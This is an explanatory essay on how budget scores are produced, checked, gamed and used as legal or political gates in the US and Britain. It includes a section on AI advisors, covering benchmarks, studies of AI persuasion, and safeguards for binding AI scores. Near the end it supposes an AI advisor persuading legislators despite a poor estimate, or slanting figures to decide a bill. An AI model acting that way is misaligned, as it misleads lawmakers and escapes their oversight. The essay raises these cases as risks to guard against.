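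In June 2025, CBO published both kinds of estimate for the House version of that year's tax and spending law. The conventional estimate was that the bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, and the dynamic estimate was $2.8 trillion. CBO expected growth to reduce deficits by about $85 billion, but it also expected the extra borrowing to raise interest rates, adding about $441 billion to interest on debt that was already in the baseline. White House economists expected growth from the Senate version's tax provisions to reduce deficits by more than $2 trillion. The differences between the two versions were far too small to explain that gap.

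That example undermines the common belief that dynamic scoring always helps tax cuts. It also supports the opponents' complaint about uncertainty, since economists disagreed even about whether the feedback would make the deficit larger or smaller. From 1997 to 2018, various congressional rules permitted or required dynamic estimates. According to Lynch and Gravelle, Congress used them only for information and never to decide whether a bill obeyed the budget rules. This was probably the right use for them.

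CBO has made some exceptions even in ordinary scores. For large immigration bills, it counted the additional workers and their effect on output. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, argued that assuming no change in output would have ignored one of the bills' main effects. Preschool is harder to score because it would affect the workforce less directly. The analyst would have to estimate how many parents want to work but cannot, then how many of them would find jobs. Sarin thinks current practice largely misses such effects of spending programmes. Congress could address this by requesting dynamic estimates for major spending bills as well as tax bills.

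### How accurate the estimates have been

CBO regularly compares its baseline projections with what later happened to spending, revenue, deficits and debt. Its evaluations have found that its revenue projections are too high on average, especially for years further ahead, partly because CBO does not try to predict recessions. Errors for a single year can also be large. In May 2022, CBO projected a deficit of $984 billion for the fiscal year that would begin that October, but the actual deficit was about $1.7 trillion. Revenue was roughly $450 billion lower than projected and spending about $260 billion higher, though Congress passed some new laws after CBO made the projection.

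The accuracy of whole-budget projections is a poor guide to the accuracy of a score. Errors in individual programmes partly cancel in the total, and a fall in the stock market can reduce revenue regardless of what Congress has passed. Judging scores requires looking at particular laws, and the evidence on those is limited to scattered cases.

The estimate for the 2022 clean-energy tax credits is one of the best-known scoring errors. Sarin cites an academic estimate of their cost that is three to four times the official score. Some of the gap arises because the official scorers estimated the change from earlier policy, while the academics estimated the total cost, including credits the government would have paid anyway. But companies and households also claimed some of the credits more than the scorers had expected, partly because of new regulations on electric vehicle production that had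 not been issued when JCT scored the credits in 2022. So the official score was too low, but by much less than a comparison of the two estimates suggests.

In the second case, Clyde accused CBO of predicting far too much revenue from the extra money for tax enforcement in the 2022 law. CBO had forecast $2.0 billion for 2023 and $5.1 billion for 2024, or $7.1 billion in total. Clyde compared this with the $1.3 billion that the Biden administration reported and concluded that actual collections were 18 percent of the forecast.

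The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) replied that the $1.3 billion covered only certain initiatives through 6 September 2024, including the pursuit of high-income people who had not filed tax returns or who had tax debts. The IRS had not tracked all the revenue that came from the new funding, and it had not released the data CBO would need to estimate the total. CBO therefore said it was unclear how the actual return on the funding differed from its forecast.

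Clyde's 18 percent compares part of the revenue with a forecast of all of it, so it is not a valid measure of the error. But CBO's reply does not show that the forecast was right. CBO had already lowered its projections in February 2024, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. The IRS also spent the money differently from the plan it had given CBO in 2021, and Congress later took some of it back. The original forecast was probably too high for the first two years. It is still unknown whether CBO was also wrong about how much an experienced auditor brings in.

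### Why mistakes teach scorers so little

A scorer may never find out what a law did, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained. Several other things change at the same time as the law, and the budget records only the combined result.

The immigration provision is expected to reduce subsidised enrolment from 2027, but other changes may reduce it too. Larger subsidies expired at the end of 2025, and the government has resumed regular checks for people who hold both a marketplace plan and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. CBO expects the number of people with both to drop significantly in 2026. If enrolment then falls further in 2027, analysts checking the score will have to estimate how much of the decline to attribute to each change.

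Some effects are easier to observe than others. In the school meals example, the cargo fee is new, so an accountant could add up the payments and compare them with the predicted $1.5 billion a year. But the accountant couldn't tell from the total how much trade had moved to foreign ports to avoid the fee. The revenue from extra tax enforcement is much harder to measure, because it arrives mixed with all other tax revenue and audits may also persuade people who aren't audited to pay.

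Congress also often amends a proposal after its first score, so the estimate that attracted attention may describe a bill that never became law. In that case, the analyst never learns whether the estimate was right.

Scorers can still learn about the assumptions behind an estimate when they can't check the final figure. CBO says its future estimates of enforcement funding will reflect the difficulty of hiring skilled auditors. It learned of that difficulty from the IRS's delays, without knowing how much revenue the law had raised. Similarly, an analyst could check how many states joined a preschool programme even if nobody could measure its full effect on the budget.

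A look-back compares a score with what later happened, and Clyde was in effect asking for one. Representative Brandon Gill's H.R. 6140 is a small step in this direction. It would require the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to publish, by the end of each December, the release dates of the next year's major reports, including its report on the accuracy of budget projections for the latest fiscal year. CBO says it could comply and already announces many such dates. But the accuracy report covers the whole budget, so the bill would not show whether CBO had been right about the clean-energy credits or the IRS.

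A more useful requirement would begin when Congress passes the law. CBO would list the few assumptions that matter most to the score, such as the number of auditors hired by a certain date, and the agency running the programme would have to track them. If the IRS had tracked its collections this way, Clyde and CBO would have had firmer evidence to argue about. The work would take staff time, and CBO already receives more requests than it can handle, so Congress should require look-backs only for the largest laws. It should also expect members to quote unfavourable results selectively, as they already do without look-backs.

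### How a range becomes one figure

CBO's analysts know that a range would describe their knowledge better than a single number, but they usually publish one figure because Congress has to compare it with a limit. If a bill might reduce the deficit by $10 billion or increase it by $20 billion, Congress cannot tell from that range whether the bill breaks a rule against adding to the deficit. Sarin reports that CBO considers a specific figure "necessary for the enforcement of budget rules".

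The estimate is supposed to lie in the middle, so that the true cost is as likely to be higher as lower. Scores that meet this standard can still be too low on average. Suppose a new tax credit has an equal chance of costing $20 billion, $30 billion or $100 billion. The middle value is $30 billion, but the average is $50 billion. If Congress passed many such credits and budgeted $30 billion for each, it would fall short by an average of $20 billion per credit. Credits without an overall cap can have this problem, because a surge in demand can multiply the cost while weak demand can only reduce it to zero.

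Sarin also objects that choosing among plausible assumptions is partly a matter of judgment, but politicians who see only the final figure take it for a technical fact. She is right that most readers never see those choices, although CBO does describe major uncertainties in many of its estimates. A better format would keep the single figure for enforcing budget rules and add a likely range and the assumption that matters most. For preschool, the estimate might also have given the score if only half the expected states joined.

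### What tests of AI systems cover

No published benchmark tests an AI system on all these steps. The closest ones cover two of them, calculating taxes and benefits for individual households and predicting how households behave.

Frontier models are already good at the calculations. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how well models work out 18 taxes, benefits and related items for 100 American households without a calculator, search engine or other tool. Among the 46 models in the results of 30 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol came first. It got exactly the right answer 95.0 percent of the time and cost less than three cents per household. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 93.7 percent.

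Models have improved quickly. In July 2025, Bock, Molisee and colleagues reported in *TaxCalcBench* that the best models correctly calculated less than a third of federal tax returns, even in a simplified set. The models misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. TaxCalcBench and PolicyBench count success differently, though, because one wrong line makes a whole TaxCalcBench return wrong. If errors on PolicyBench were random, a model that got 95 percent of items right would get all 18 right for only about 40 percent of households. Errors probably cluster in complicated households, so the real share should be higher.

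Anyone who runs an AI advisor should also check how scores vary between versions and settings, because a routine upgrade or a technical setting could lower accuracy by several points without the operator noticing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.6 percent, more than four points below GPT-6 Sol, which had come out a week earlier. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0 percent when the format of the request switched off its extended reasoning, and 90.0 percent when it could reason first.

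The 95 percent matters less for scoring bills than it seems to. PolicyEngine checks the answers against its own software, which already performs these calculations, and a model that agreed with it perfectly would repeat any errors in it. A well-designed AI scorer would run a microsimulation program instead of doing the calculations itself. PolicyBench also uses existing rules, whereas someone scoring a bill has to translate new rules into a calculation.

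In practice, some of the facts are often missing. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gave nine models incomplete tax cases, along with official guidance and tools for filling in a return. A simulated taxpayer had the missing facts but answered only the specific question asked. DAPLab found that tax filing remains challenging for the models. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can guide people through food assistance, the top accuracy was 76.93 percent in October. Scorers often lack facts too, but when a bill leaves an eligibility rule to an agency, for example, nobody has the answer yet.

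*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on behaviour. It uses six surveys of American households to build 32 prediction tasks about spending, jobs, housing, expected inflation and similar topics. Thirteen models received a household's past answers and the state of the economy, then predicted its next answer. The paper compares their predictions with a simple forecast that nothing would change.

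For numerical answers, such as spending in dollars, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an error 12.2 percent smaller than the no-change forecast. An older kind of machine learning, trained separately on each task, reduced the error by 19 percent. The models did about as well on surveys published after their training data ended, so they were probably not just repeating answers from that data.

Some tasks concerned the effects of policy, including the tax rebates of 2001 and the stimulus payments of 2008. The no-change forecast for these tasks assumes that people do not respond at all. Fable 5.1 reduced the numerical error by 13.6 percent, which suggests that it has learned something about how families react. This is encouraging for an AI scorer, but the improvement is modest.

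Huang and colleagues also found that models' predictions were systematically too high on some tasks and too low on others. This bias matters more for a score than the average error for one household, because random errors about individual families largely cancel in a total over millions of them. But if a model overestimates extra spending by $50 for each of 100 million families that receive a payment, the total is $5 billion too high. Scorers can correct such a bias when they can detect it in past data, but a new kind of policy has no past data.

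These results also don't show whether a model can accurately state its own uncertainty. HouseholdBench includes probabilities, but they are the ones households would give. For instance, the models had to predict what chances a person would assign to different rates of inflation. None beat the no-change forecast, because people repeat their earlier answers more often than the models predicted. To test calibration, researchers would need to ask a model for 80 percent ranges around its own estimates and check whether about 80 percent of the outcomes fall inside them.

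So few scores can ever be checked against a result that they are a poor way to test an AI advisor's uncertainty ranges. An operator could instead ask the advisor for ranges on figures that governments will soon publish, such as next quarter's customs revenue or the number of people on food assistance in March. A few hundred such questions would show whether its ranges are usually too narrow. Good results would not guarantee good ranges for a new preschool programme ten years ahead, but an advisor that fails on next quarter's revenue should not be giving ranges for bills.

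Running the model many times is no substitute, because every run may share the same mistake, such as assuming that all states will join the preschool programme.

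## Deciding what the number will trigger

The harm from an error in a score depends on how the score is used. A score can be information that politicians weigh along with everything else. It can be a political test, when a bill's sponsors have publicly promised to stay under some figure. Or it can be a legal gate, when a score beyond a set limit blocks the bill or triggers automatic cuts.

The school meals bill would add $5 billion to the deficit over ten years. If the score is only information, legislators may decide that the meals are worth the money. If the sponsors have promised that the bill will pay for itself, the score embarrasses them, and they will probably raise the cargo fee. If a budget rule forbids any increase in the deficit, one opponent's objection is enough to defeat the bill unless its supporters rewrite it or find the votes to waive the rule.

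Officially, CBO only supplies information. Its general counsel, Hadley (2024), points out in *The Intersection of Legislative Drafting and Federal Budgeting* that the Budget Committees need not use its estimates even to enforce budget rules. But *Phil Rocco on the Democrats’ trick handcuffs* quotes two senators who describe CBO as more powerful than that. Chuck Grassley said "CBO is God around here", and Ron Wyden described the history of health reform as members "sending health legislation off to the Congressional Budget Office to die". Sarin adds that members often refuse to vote until they have seen a score, a habit that has outlasted many of the rules that first made scores important.

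### The American gates

Congress passed the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, or PAYGO, in 2010 to make itself pay for new tax cuts and benefits. The White House budget office, OMB, records the cost of each new law on five-year and ten-year scorecards. If either shows a debit at the end of the annual session, the president must order across-the-board spending cuts, known as sequestration. The Act exempts some of the largest programmes, including Social Security and Medicaid, and limits the cut to Medicare to 4 percent (Congressional Research Service [CRS], 2025).

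No president has had to order these cuts under the 2010 Act. Congress either writes a clause into an expensive law to keep its cost off the scorecards or passes another law that erases the balance. CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* gives the totals for both.

| Costs removed, 2010–2025 | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
| --- | --- | --- |
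| Kept off the scorecards from the start | $4.70 trillion | $7.83 trillion |
| Erased later, by five laws | $4.88 trillion | $6.85 trillion |

A reconciliation bill cannot exempt itself from PAYGO, as House Budget Committee Democrats point out, so Congress needed a separate law to erase the cost of the 2025 tax and spending law from the PAYGO scorecards. OMB estimated that the year's laws would add $2.6 trillion to deficits through 2030, according to *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. Spread over five years, that meant a debit of $529 billion in the first year and cuts of up to $200 billion. In November, Congress reset the scorecards to zero in the funding law that ended a government shutdown. Congress used a funding bill because the reset needed 60 votes in the Senate and a funding bill could attract them, according to Romina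 Boccia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, in the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*.

An earlier PAYGO law ended much the same way. Congress set all of that law's remaining balances to zero in December 2002, according to CRS's *The Statutory PAYGO Process for Budget Enforcement*. Automatic cuts have sometimes taken effect under other rules. Keith's *Techniques for Preventing a Budget Sequester* (2002) counts five sequesters over the 17 fiscal years that began with 1986. Cuts to some benefit programmes also began under a 2011 law, and Congress has repeatedly extended those cuts.

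PAYGO may be more useful than its waivers suggest, because they leave out the bills that nobody brought forward. CRFB's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* argues that the law has stopped many deficit-financed bills before Congress considered them. American Action Forum observes that Congress often offsets the cost of routine legislation and saves its exemptions for expensive laws. That seems plausible, though nobody can count the bills that PAYGO deterred. The White House (2026) counted 21 new laws in 2025 that cost or saved less than $500,000 in each window, but many of them would have been cheap even without a rule.

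The Byrd rule is harder to escape, because a waiver takes three-fifths of the Senate. It bars reconciliation bills from increasing deficits after the budget window, and it lets a senator object to any provision that changes neither spending nor revenue. A score of zero can therefore lead to a provision's removal from the bill. Kysar (2018), in *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process*, reports that the minority party formally invoked the rule five times in the 1980s and more than eighty times in the 1990s. Objections under the rule stripped 150 provisions from the 1993 budget law. In 2017, they removed the official title from the bill known as the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act.

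A majority that cannot waive a budget rule can sometimes change what the rule blocks. Congress used reconciliation to reduce deficits until the late 1990s, when the Senate parliamentarian accepted a bill that would increase them. In 2007, Democratic majorities in both chambers banned such bills, and Republicans repealed the bans after they regained power. Graham's choice of baseline in 2025 went further by changing the number that the Byrd rule applied to while leaving the rule in place.

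### Laws drafted to fit

Scores probably have more influence while staff are still writing a bill than when a senator objects to it on the floor. Bressman and Gluck, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed 137 congressional drafters and found that they routinely changed the text of bills to meet a budget goal. One drafter said of tax and spending programmes that "you live and die by the score". The survey relies on drafters' own accounts, so it cannot show how much a typical bill changes. The practice is legitimate, since a budget limit would be pointless if drafters ignored it, but it can produce a law that nobody would otherwise have designed.

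For example, the 2003 budget plan set aside $400 billion over ten years for a Medicare drug benefit, and CBO scored the bill that Congress passed that year at $395 billion. (The administration's actuary expected it to cost far more, but Congress did not see that estimate before voting.) The drafters left a gap in the middle of the coverage so that they could help most retirees a little and the sickest a lot within the $400 billion.

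| A retiree's drug costs in 2006 | Share the retiree paid | Most the programme paid in this band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $250 | 100 percent | $0 |
| $250 to $2,250 | 25 percent | $1,500 |
| $2,250 to $5,100 | 100 percent | $0 |
| Above $5,100 | about 5 percent | no limit |

A retiree with drug costs of $2,250 paid $750, apart from premiums, and one with costs of $5,100 paid $3,600. The programme paid $1,500 for each of them. There is no obvious medical reason for insurance to stop just as someone becomes sicker and start again later. The gap kept the benefit within the budget limit, and Congress began to close it in 2010.

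The other two cases were about classification, or whether money that passes between private parties belongs in the government's accounts. President Bill Clinton's health plan would have required employers and households to pay premiums to new regional bodies called health alliances, which would have passed the money to insurers. The administration had not counted those premiums as federal revenue. In February 1994, CBO's *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal* concluded that it should, because the plan would create a federal entitlement and fund it with compulsory payments, and the alliances would act mainly as agents of the federal government. Neither budget precedent nor the 1967 commission on budget concepts gave a definite answer, and CBO urged the president and Congress to settle the question in legislation.

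The same report estimated that the plan would add more than $70 billion to deficits between 1995 and 2000, while the administration expected a reduction of about $60 billion. CBO thought this difference small compared with the uncertainty of the projections, and it expected almost no effect on the deficit by 2004. But opponents could now cite CBO when they called the premiums taxes. The plan never reached a vote in either chamber. It faced plenty of other opposition, so CBO's ruling can explain only part of its defeat.

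Congress had more warning in 2009. In May, CBO published the criteria it would use to decide when regulation turns private insurance into a government programme. The main one was how much choice insurance sellers and buyers still had. The Senate's health bill passed that test until Senate leaders considered requiring insurers to spend at least 90 percent of premiums on medical care and refund any shortfall to customers. Appel (2009) notes in *How Has The Bill Changed?* that states typically required only 55 to 60 percent, and that Senator Harry Reid had raised the figure to 90 to make up for dropping a government-run insurance plan.

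CBO's *Budgetary Treatment of Proposals to Regulate Medical Loss Ratios*, dated 13 December, explained that if the requirement affected most insurers, some would cut profits or manage care less tightly, and others would leave the market, so customers would have less choice. Together with the bill's other rules, such a requirement would make health insurance "an essentially governmental program", and every premium and claim would belong in the federal budget. CBO admitted that it was difficult to pick an exact threshold, but it named two safe levels, 80 percent for individuals and small firms and 85 percent for large groups. Both the amended bill and the law used those figures.

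The new accounting would not have changed what any family paid for insurance, but it would have made the government look much bigger. A rule about refunds for patients therefore depended on an analyst's view of where the private sector ends, and no later event could show whether that view was right. CBO at least said in advance which levels would avoid the new accounting, so Congress could redesign the rule instead of losing it, as it might have in 1994.

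A score's assumptions may even affect what a law means. *The "CBO Canon" and the Debate Over Tax Credits* (Gluck, 2012) proposes that courts read an ambiguous law in the way that best fits the score Congress relied on. The dispute at the time was whether the 2010 health law offered subsidies in states where the federal government ran the insurance marketplace. CBO had assumed throughout that the law did. The Supreme Court upheld the subsidies in 2015 based on the law's wider structure, so the proposal remains untested, but it is a reason for any scorer to write down its assumptions.

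### Britain's £9.9 billion margin

Britain's fiscal rules carry no automatic penalty, so formally the OBR's verdict is only a political test. In the spring of 2025, however, it worked much like a binding requirement. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had promised that tax revenue would cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30. In October 2024 the OBR expected her to meet that rule with £9.9 billion to spare. By March it expected her to miss it by £4.1 billion without new measures.

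On 18 March ministers announced cuts to health and disability benefits, which they said would save more than £5 billion a year by 2029–30. The OBR's provisional estimate was reportedly about £3.4 billion. Eight days later, Reeves made further cuts. She froze a health supplement for new claimants, which ministers had already planned to halve, and trimmed a planned increase in the basic rate of universal credit, the main working-age benefit. The OBR's March forecast put the savings from the final package at £4.8 billion. With the government's other measures, the margin returned to £9.9 billion, exactly its October level.

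The two estimates of the welfare savings differ by £1.4 billion, about 0.1 percent of public spending in 2029–30. Even after the extra cuts, the OBR gave the government only a 54 percent chance of meeting its rule. The late changes barely affected that chance, but they would meaningfully reduce the incomes of people who fell ill after the new rates began.

The savings did not last. In July ministers withdrew a stricter test for disability payments, one of the main sources of the savings, because so many of their own MPs opposed it. In November Reeves raised taxes and more than doubled the margin, to about £22 billion. The government also decided that the OBR should judge compliance with the rules once a year instead of twice. The larger margin and the single yearly judgment make it less likely that a small revision to a forecast will force a new policy within a week.

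### Who decides when a gate binds

Supporters of gates expect that, without a limit, politicians will hand out benefits and leave later governments to pay. The $400 billion limit forced Congress to choose which drug costs to cover. Critics reply that the real decision moves to whoever computes the number. In 2009, CBO's staff effectively decided how much insurers should spend on care, though they never set out to.

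Politicians keep more control than this criticism implies. Congress can keep trillions of dollars off a scorecard, and Reeves herself chose to leave such a thin margin and to fill the gap with welfare cuts. Gates mostly bind people who lack the votes to get around them, such as the sponsor of a routine bill or a majority with fewer than 60 senators. When enough is at stake, such a majority has a strong reason to take control of the number, so a strict gate puts more pressure on the scorer than a weak one.

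The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains that OMB generally enforces PAYGO using its own estimates. Congress can require OMB to use estimates from CBO and JCT instead, but it has rarely done so. This is a weakness in PAYGO, because Congress still relies on figures from the president's staff, the arrangement it rebelled against in 1974.

A gate does the least damage when few bills fall close to the line. Congress could treat any score within the usual margin of error as undecided and hold a separate recorded vote on whether to accept the possible cost. Members would then have to defend the spending openly instead of erasing it months later in a funding bill. Drafters would soon learn to aim for the generous end of the undecided range, so the range would have to be narrow. Even so, this rule would be more honest than treating a $1 billion difference as meaningful when the estimate could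 be wrong by $20 billion.

### Letting an AI score bind

A government could use an AI advisor's score in any of these ways. Officials may be less prone than is commonly feared to treat even an advisory score as binding because they trust computers too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or human experts, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from the algorithm.

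Officials can also notice when a system is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault made a computer display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

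Neither result is very reassuring for budget scoring. If people defer to an algorithm about as much as to experts, an AI score might receive the considerable deference that CBO's scores already get. And a legislator who reads a score for universal preschool knows far less about the policy than the hotline worker knows about the case. An advisory AI score is safest when its readers also have a rival estimate, or at least a list of the assumptions that matter most. If the score legally determines whether a bill can advance, even a reader who spots a mistake may be unable to act on it, so the rule needs a way to challenge a score before it takes effect.

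*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This persuasiveness matters most when a score serves as a political test. An AI advisor that estimates a bill's cost and then discusses the bill with undecided members could win votes by arguing well even if its estimate were poor. The system that produces the score should therefore explain its calculation and leave advocacy to others, as CBO's analysts do.

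Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The participants were not legislators with a bill to defend, so the figures may not apply to legislators. But the large effect of open persuasion suggests that telling users in a label that a system is trying to convince them would not protect them much.

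The small effect of covert persuasion is reassuring only if the score is advisory, because a slanted advisor then has to convince people before it can affect the decision. If the law instead makes a bill's progress depend on whether its score crosses a threshold, slanting the estimate by $1 billion could stop the bill, or let it through, without changing anyone's opinion. A government that wants a binding AI score should therefore test the figures themselves for slant, however neutral the system sounds in conversation.

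When a rule uses a score to decide whether a bill can proceed, even an unbiased AI advisor can cause problems if its answers vary. Suppose the school meals bill now includes a cargo fee high enough to cover its full cost, and a budget rule bars any increase in the deficit. An AI advisor scores the bill several times, and the results range from a $300 million saving to a $300 million cost. The sponsor will submit a result that shows a saving, and an opponent will submit one that shows a cost. Before anyone submits a bill, the rule has to specify the model version, the settings, the number of runs and how to combine them. If the operator later replaces the model, bills already under consideration should keep the old one, because otherwise the change of model could determine whether they pass.

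These precautions would make a binding score consistent, but a number that can stop a law should meet a higher standard than consistency. For now, an AI score should inform debate or prompt a second look at a bill, with no automatic consequences. Where a score must determine whether a bill can proceed, a named official or office should adopt the figure and answer for it. They need enough time and staff to examine the score and reject it, because signing every score within minutes provides no check.

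## Detecting proposals written to beat the scorer

When a score has consequences, drafters can meet a limit by making the bill cheaper, as Congress did in 2003 when it left a gap in Medicare's drug coverage. They can also game the score by making the bill look cheaper without a matching change in its real cost. *Playing By the (Budget) Rules*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, describes 20 types of budget gimmick. Most are legal, and scorers usually know about them but must follow the rules that make them work.

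### Moving costs outside the window

A policy that costs $20 billion a year has a ten-year score of $200 billion if it starts at once. If it starts in year four, the budget window contains only seven years of spending and the score falls to $140 billion, although the annual cost is unchanged. The sponsor can cover that score with an offset that raises $14 billion a year for ten years. Even if the offset continues after year ten, it will raise $6 billion a year less than the policy costs.

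Congress did this on a much larger scale with the 2001 tax cuts, some of which it phased in over as long as nine years. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget notes that the law's ten-year cost stayed below $1.35 trillion, although the cuts cost nearly $190 billion in 2010 alone. The estate tax provisions cost $138 billion over the decade, $54 billion of it in the final year. The Committee found little tax-policy reason for the 2001 phase-ins, though a late start can be justified in other cases. A preschool programme, for example, needs classrooms and teachers before it can take children.

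An early expiry date has a similar effect. In 2014 the Senate passed a plan to let veterans use private health care at the government's expense, but only for three years. CBO estimated that the programme would cost $50 billion a year once fully running, so a permanent version could have cost more than $500 billion over a decade. Expiry dates also kept the ten-year cost of the 2017 tax law under $1.5 trillion, which led to the 2025 dispute over baselines.

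The boldest version dates from 1999. Kysar recounts that drafters wrote a tax cut that would expire in 2009, to satisfy the Byrd rule's ban on deficits after the budget window, and then take effect again once the window had closed. An objection under the Byrd rule removed the revival clause, and President Clinton then vetoed the bill.

Drafters can also move a single payment across the window's edge. The US government's financial year begins on 1 October. A 2015 budget law moved the 2025 due date for companies' premiums to the federal pension insurer from 2 October to 15 September. This brought $2.6 billion into the ten-year window from just outside it. The same law squeezed a year of Medicare cuts into six months, which brought about $5 billion more in savings into the window.

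Pension smoothing takes longer to reverse. Congress lets companies pay less into their pension funds for a few years. Because those contributions are tax-deductible, the companies pay more tax at first, but later they must make up the missing contributions and their tax falls. The 2014 version scored as raising $6.4 billion over ten years, all of which went to highways. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, it would raise $19 billion in the first seven years, lose almost $13 billion in the next four and probably lose at least $7 billion more after that. On those figures, the government would eventually lose slightly more than it raised.

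### Collecting premiums before paying benefits

The 2010 health law created a voluntary insurance programme called Community Living Assistance Services and Supports, or CLASS. Workers would pay monthly premiums and, if they later became disabled, receive at least $50 a day towards help with tasks such as bathing and dressing. They would have to pay premiums for five years before they could claim benefits.

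The programme would collect premiums for five years before paying any benefits, which made it look very profitable in a ten-year score. CBO (2009) estimated the cash flows of the Senate's version in a letter to the chairman of the Senate health committee.

| CLASS, Senate version, 2010–2019 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Premiums received | 87.6 |
| Benefits paid | −14.1 |
| Administrative costs | −2.6 |
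| Savings to Medicaid | 1.6 |
| Reduction in the deficit | 72.5 |

CBO estimated that CLASS, as enacted, would save $70 billion. But in the 2009 letter, four months before the law passed, it had warned that CLASS would reduce deficits by less in its second decade and, from the third, increase them by tens of billions of dollars per decade. This would happen even if the programme set its premiums high enough to stay solvent for 75 years, as the law required. A private insurer invests early premiums and uses the returns to pay later claims. CLASS would have invested its premiums in government bonds, so the government would have borrowed and spent the money, then paid interest to its own programme. That interest would have kept the fund solvent on paper without bringing new money into the budget.

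CBO detected the weakness and explained it accurately, but the ten-year figure still counted as a saving. CLASS supplied almost half of the $143 billion by which the health law was supposed to reduce deficits.

It is less clear that anyone designed CLASS to game the score. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, points out that congressional leaders wrote the health law to pay for itself without the CLASS premiums. CBO estimated that the law would reduce deficits by $73 billion even without CLASS, and Congress excluded the programme from the PAYGO test. An opponent argued in a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2011) that the "imaginary savings" had protected the bill against budget objections, but the centre's figures make that hard to accept for the ten-year total. CLASS also had supporters who just wanted affordable long-term care insurance. It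 was probably a sincere proposal whose timing happened to be very convenient, so a reviewer looking for gaming should focus on the cash flows more than the motive.

Because of the 75-year solvency rule, the health department (HHS) gave up on the programme in October 2011, before it had enrolled anyone. CBO had expected an average premium of about $123 a month. *Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS)* (Colello and Mulvey, 2013) reports that the department later priced the plan closest to the law's text at $235 to $391 a month. Healthy people would probably refuse to pay that much, and without them premiums would have to rise again. Medicare's chief actuary had warned in April 2010 of "a very serious risk" that this would make the programme unsustainable, according to HHS's *Report on the Actuarial, Marketing, and Legal Analyses of the CLASS Program* (2011).

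Until then, the savings had helped protect the programme. Because the baseline included about $70 billion in savings from CLASS, a bill to repeal it would have scored as increasing the deficit. Three days after the department's announcement, CBO explained in *The CLASS Long-Term Care Insurance Program* (2011) that it would no longer assume the programme would go ahead, so repeal would now score as zero. Congress repealed CLASS in January 2013.

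### Cancelling something that would never have happened

In January 2019 the Trump administration proposed a rule to limit the rebates that drug companies pay to Medicare insurers and the middlemen who negotiate for them. Insurers use the rebates to hold down premiums, which the government subsidises, so CBO expected the rule to cost the government $177 billion over ten years. CBO put half of that, $89 billion, in its baseline, as it usually does for proposed rules.

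Once a rule is final, the baseline includes its full effect, so a bill's sponsor can gain by waiting. If a rule would cost $100 billion, a bill to block it scores as saving $50 billion while the rule is only proposed and $100 billion once it is final. But if lawsuits and a change of president leave the final rule only a one-in-ten chance of ever taking effect, the bill's expected saving is $10 billion, a tenth of its score.

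The rebate rule became final in November 2020, but a court order delayed it, and the new Biden administration did not want to enforce it. Congress then postponed it three times and counted each delay as a saving. National Taxpayers Union's *A Timeline of the Medicare Rebate Rule Budget Gimmick* gives the first two scores below. The third comes from CBO (2022), which scored an earlier version of the bill that would have repealed the rule. The delay in the final law covered the same years of the budget window.

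| Law | New start date for the rule | Scored saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure law, November 2021 | January 2026 | $50.8 billion |
| Gun safety law, June 2022 | January 2027 | $20.9 billion |
| Reconciliation law, August 2022 | January 2032 | about $122 billion |

Together, the three laws received credit for about $194 billion in savings from stopping a rule that had never taken effect. The gun safety law increased spending by nearly $21 billion, and its one-year delay of the rule offset almost exactly that amount. The National Taxpayers Union complained that news reports described the law as fully paid for.

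Congress could have repealed the rule in 2021, but delaying it left more savings for the next bill. KFF Health News' *2+2=?* calculated that postponing the rule in the infrastructure law preserved another $130 billion for later use. After Congress delayed the rule again in the 2022 reconciliation law instead of repealing it, the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRA Changes Could Erase $500 Billion of Long-Term Savings* warned that future Congresses could use further delays as a "slush fund".

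The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reset its baseline within days when the government abandoned CLASS, but it kept the rebate rule in because the Biden administration never formally withdrew it. CBO includes a change of policy only after a clear, official and public action. Under this convention, CBO doesn't have to guess what politicians intend, but an administration can preserve an offset for its allies by leaving an unwanted rule on the books.

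The same weakness appears in annual spending bills, where Congress cancels money in benefit programmes and spends the "savings" elsewhere. *Budget Gimmicks Increase Federal Spending and Mask True Costs of Legislation* (Bogie, 2017) found $20.4 billion of such cancellations in one 2017 law, of which only $1.3 billion reduced what the government would spend. One of the largest was $7.6 billion that a children's health insurance fund had not committed to anything.

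Drafters can also take credit for revenue that would have arrived anyway. In 1985, Congress created customs fees that were to end in 1989, and it has extended them many times since. The baseline assumes they end on the date in the law, so every extension scores as new revenue. In 2017, according to Bogie, Congress paid for $1.3 billion of help for coal miners by extending the fees about three and a half months, into January 2026.

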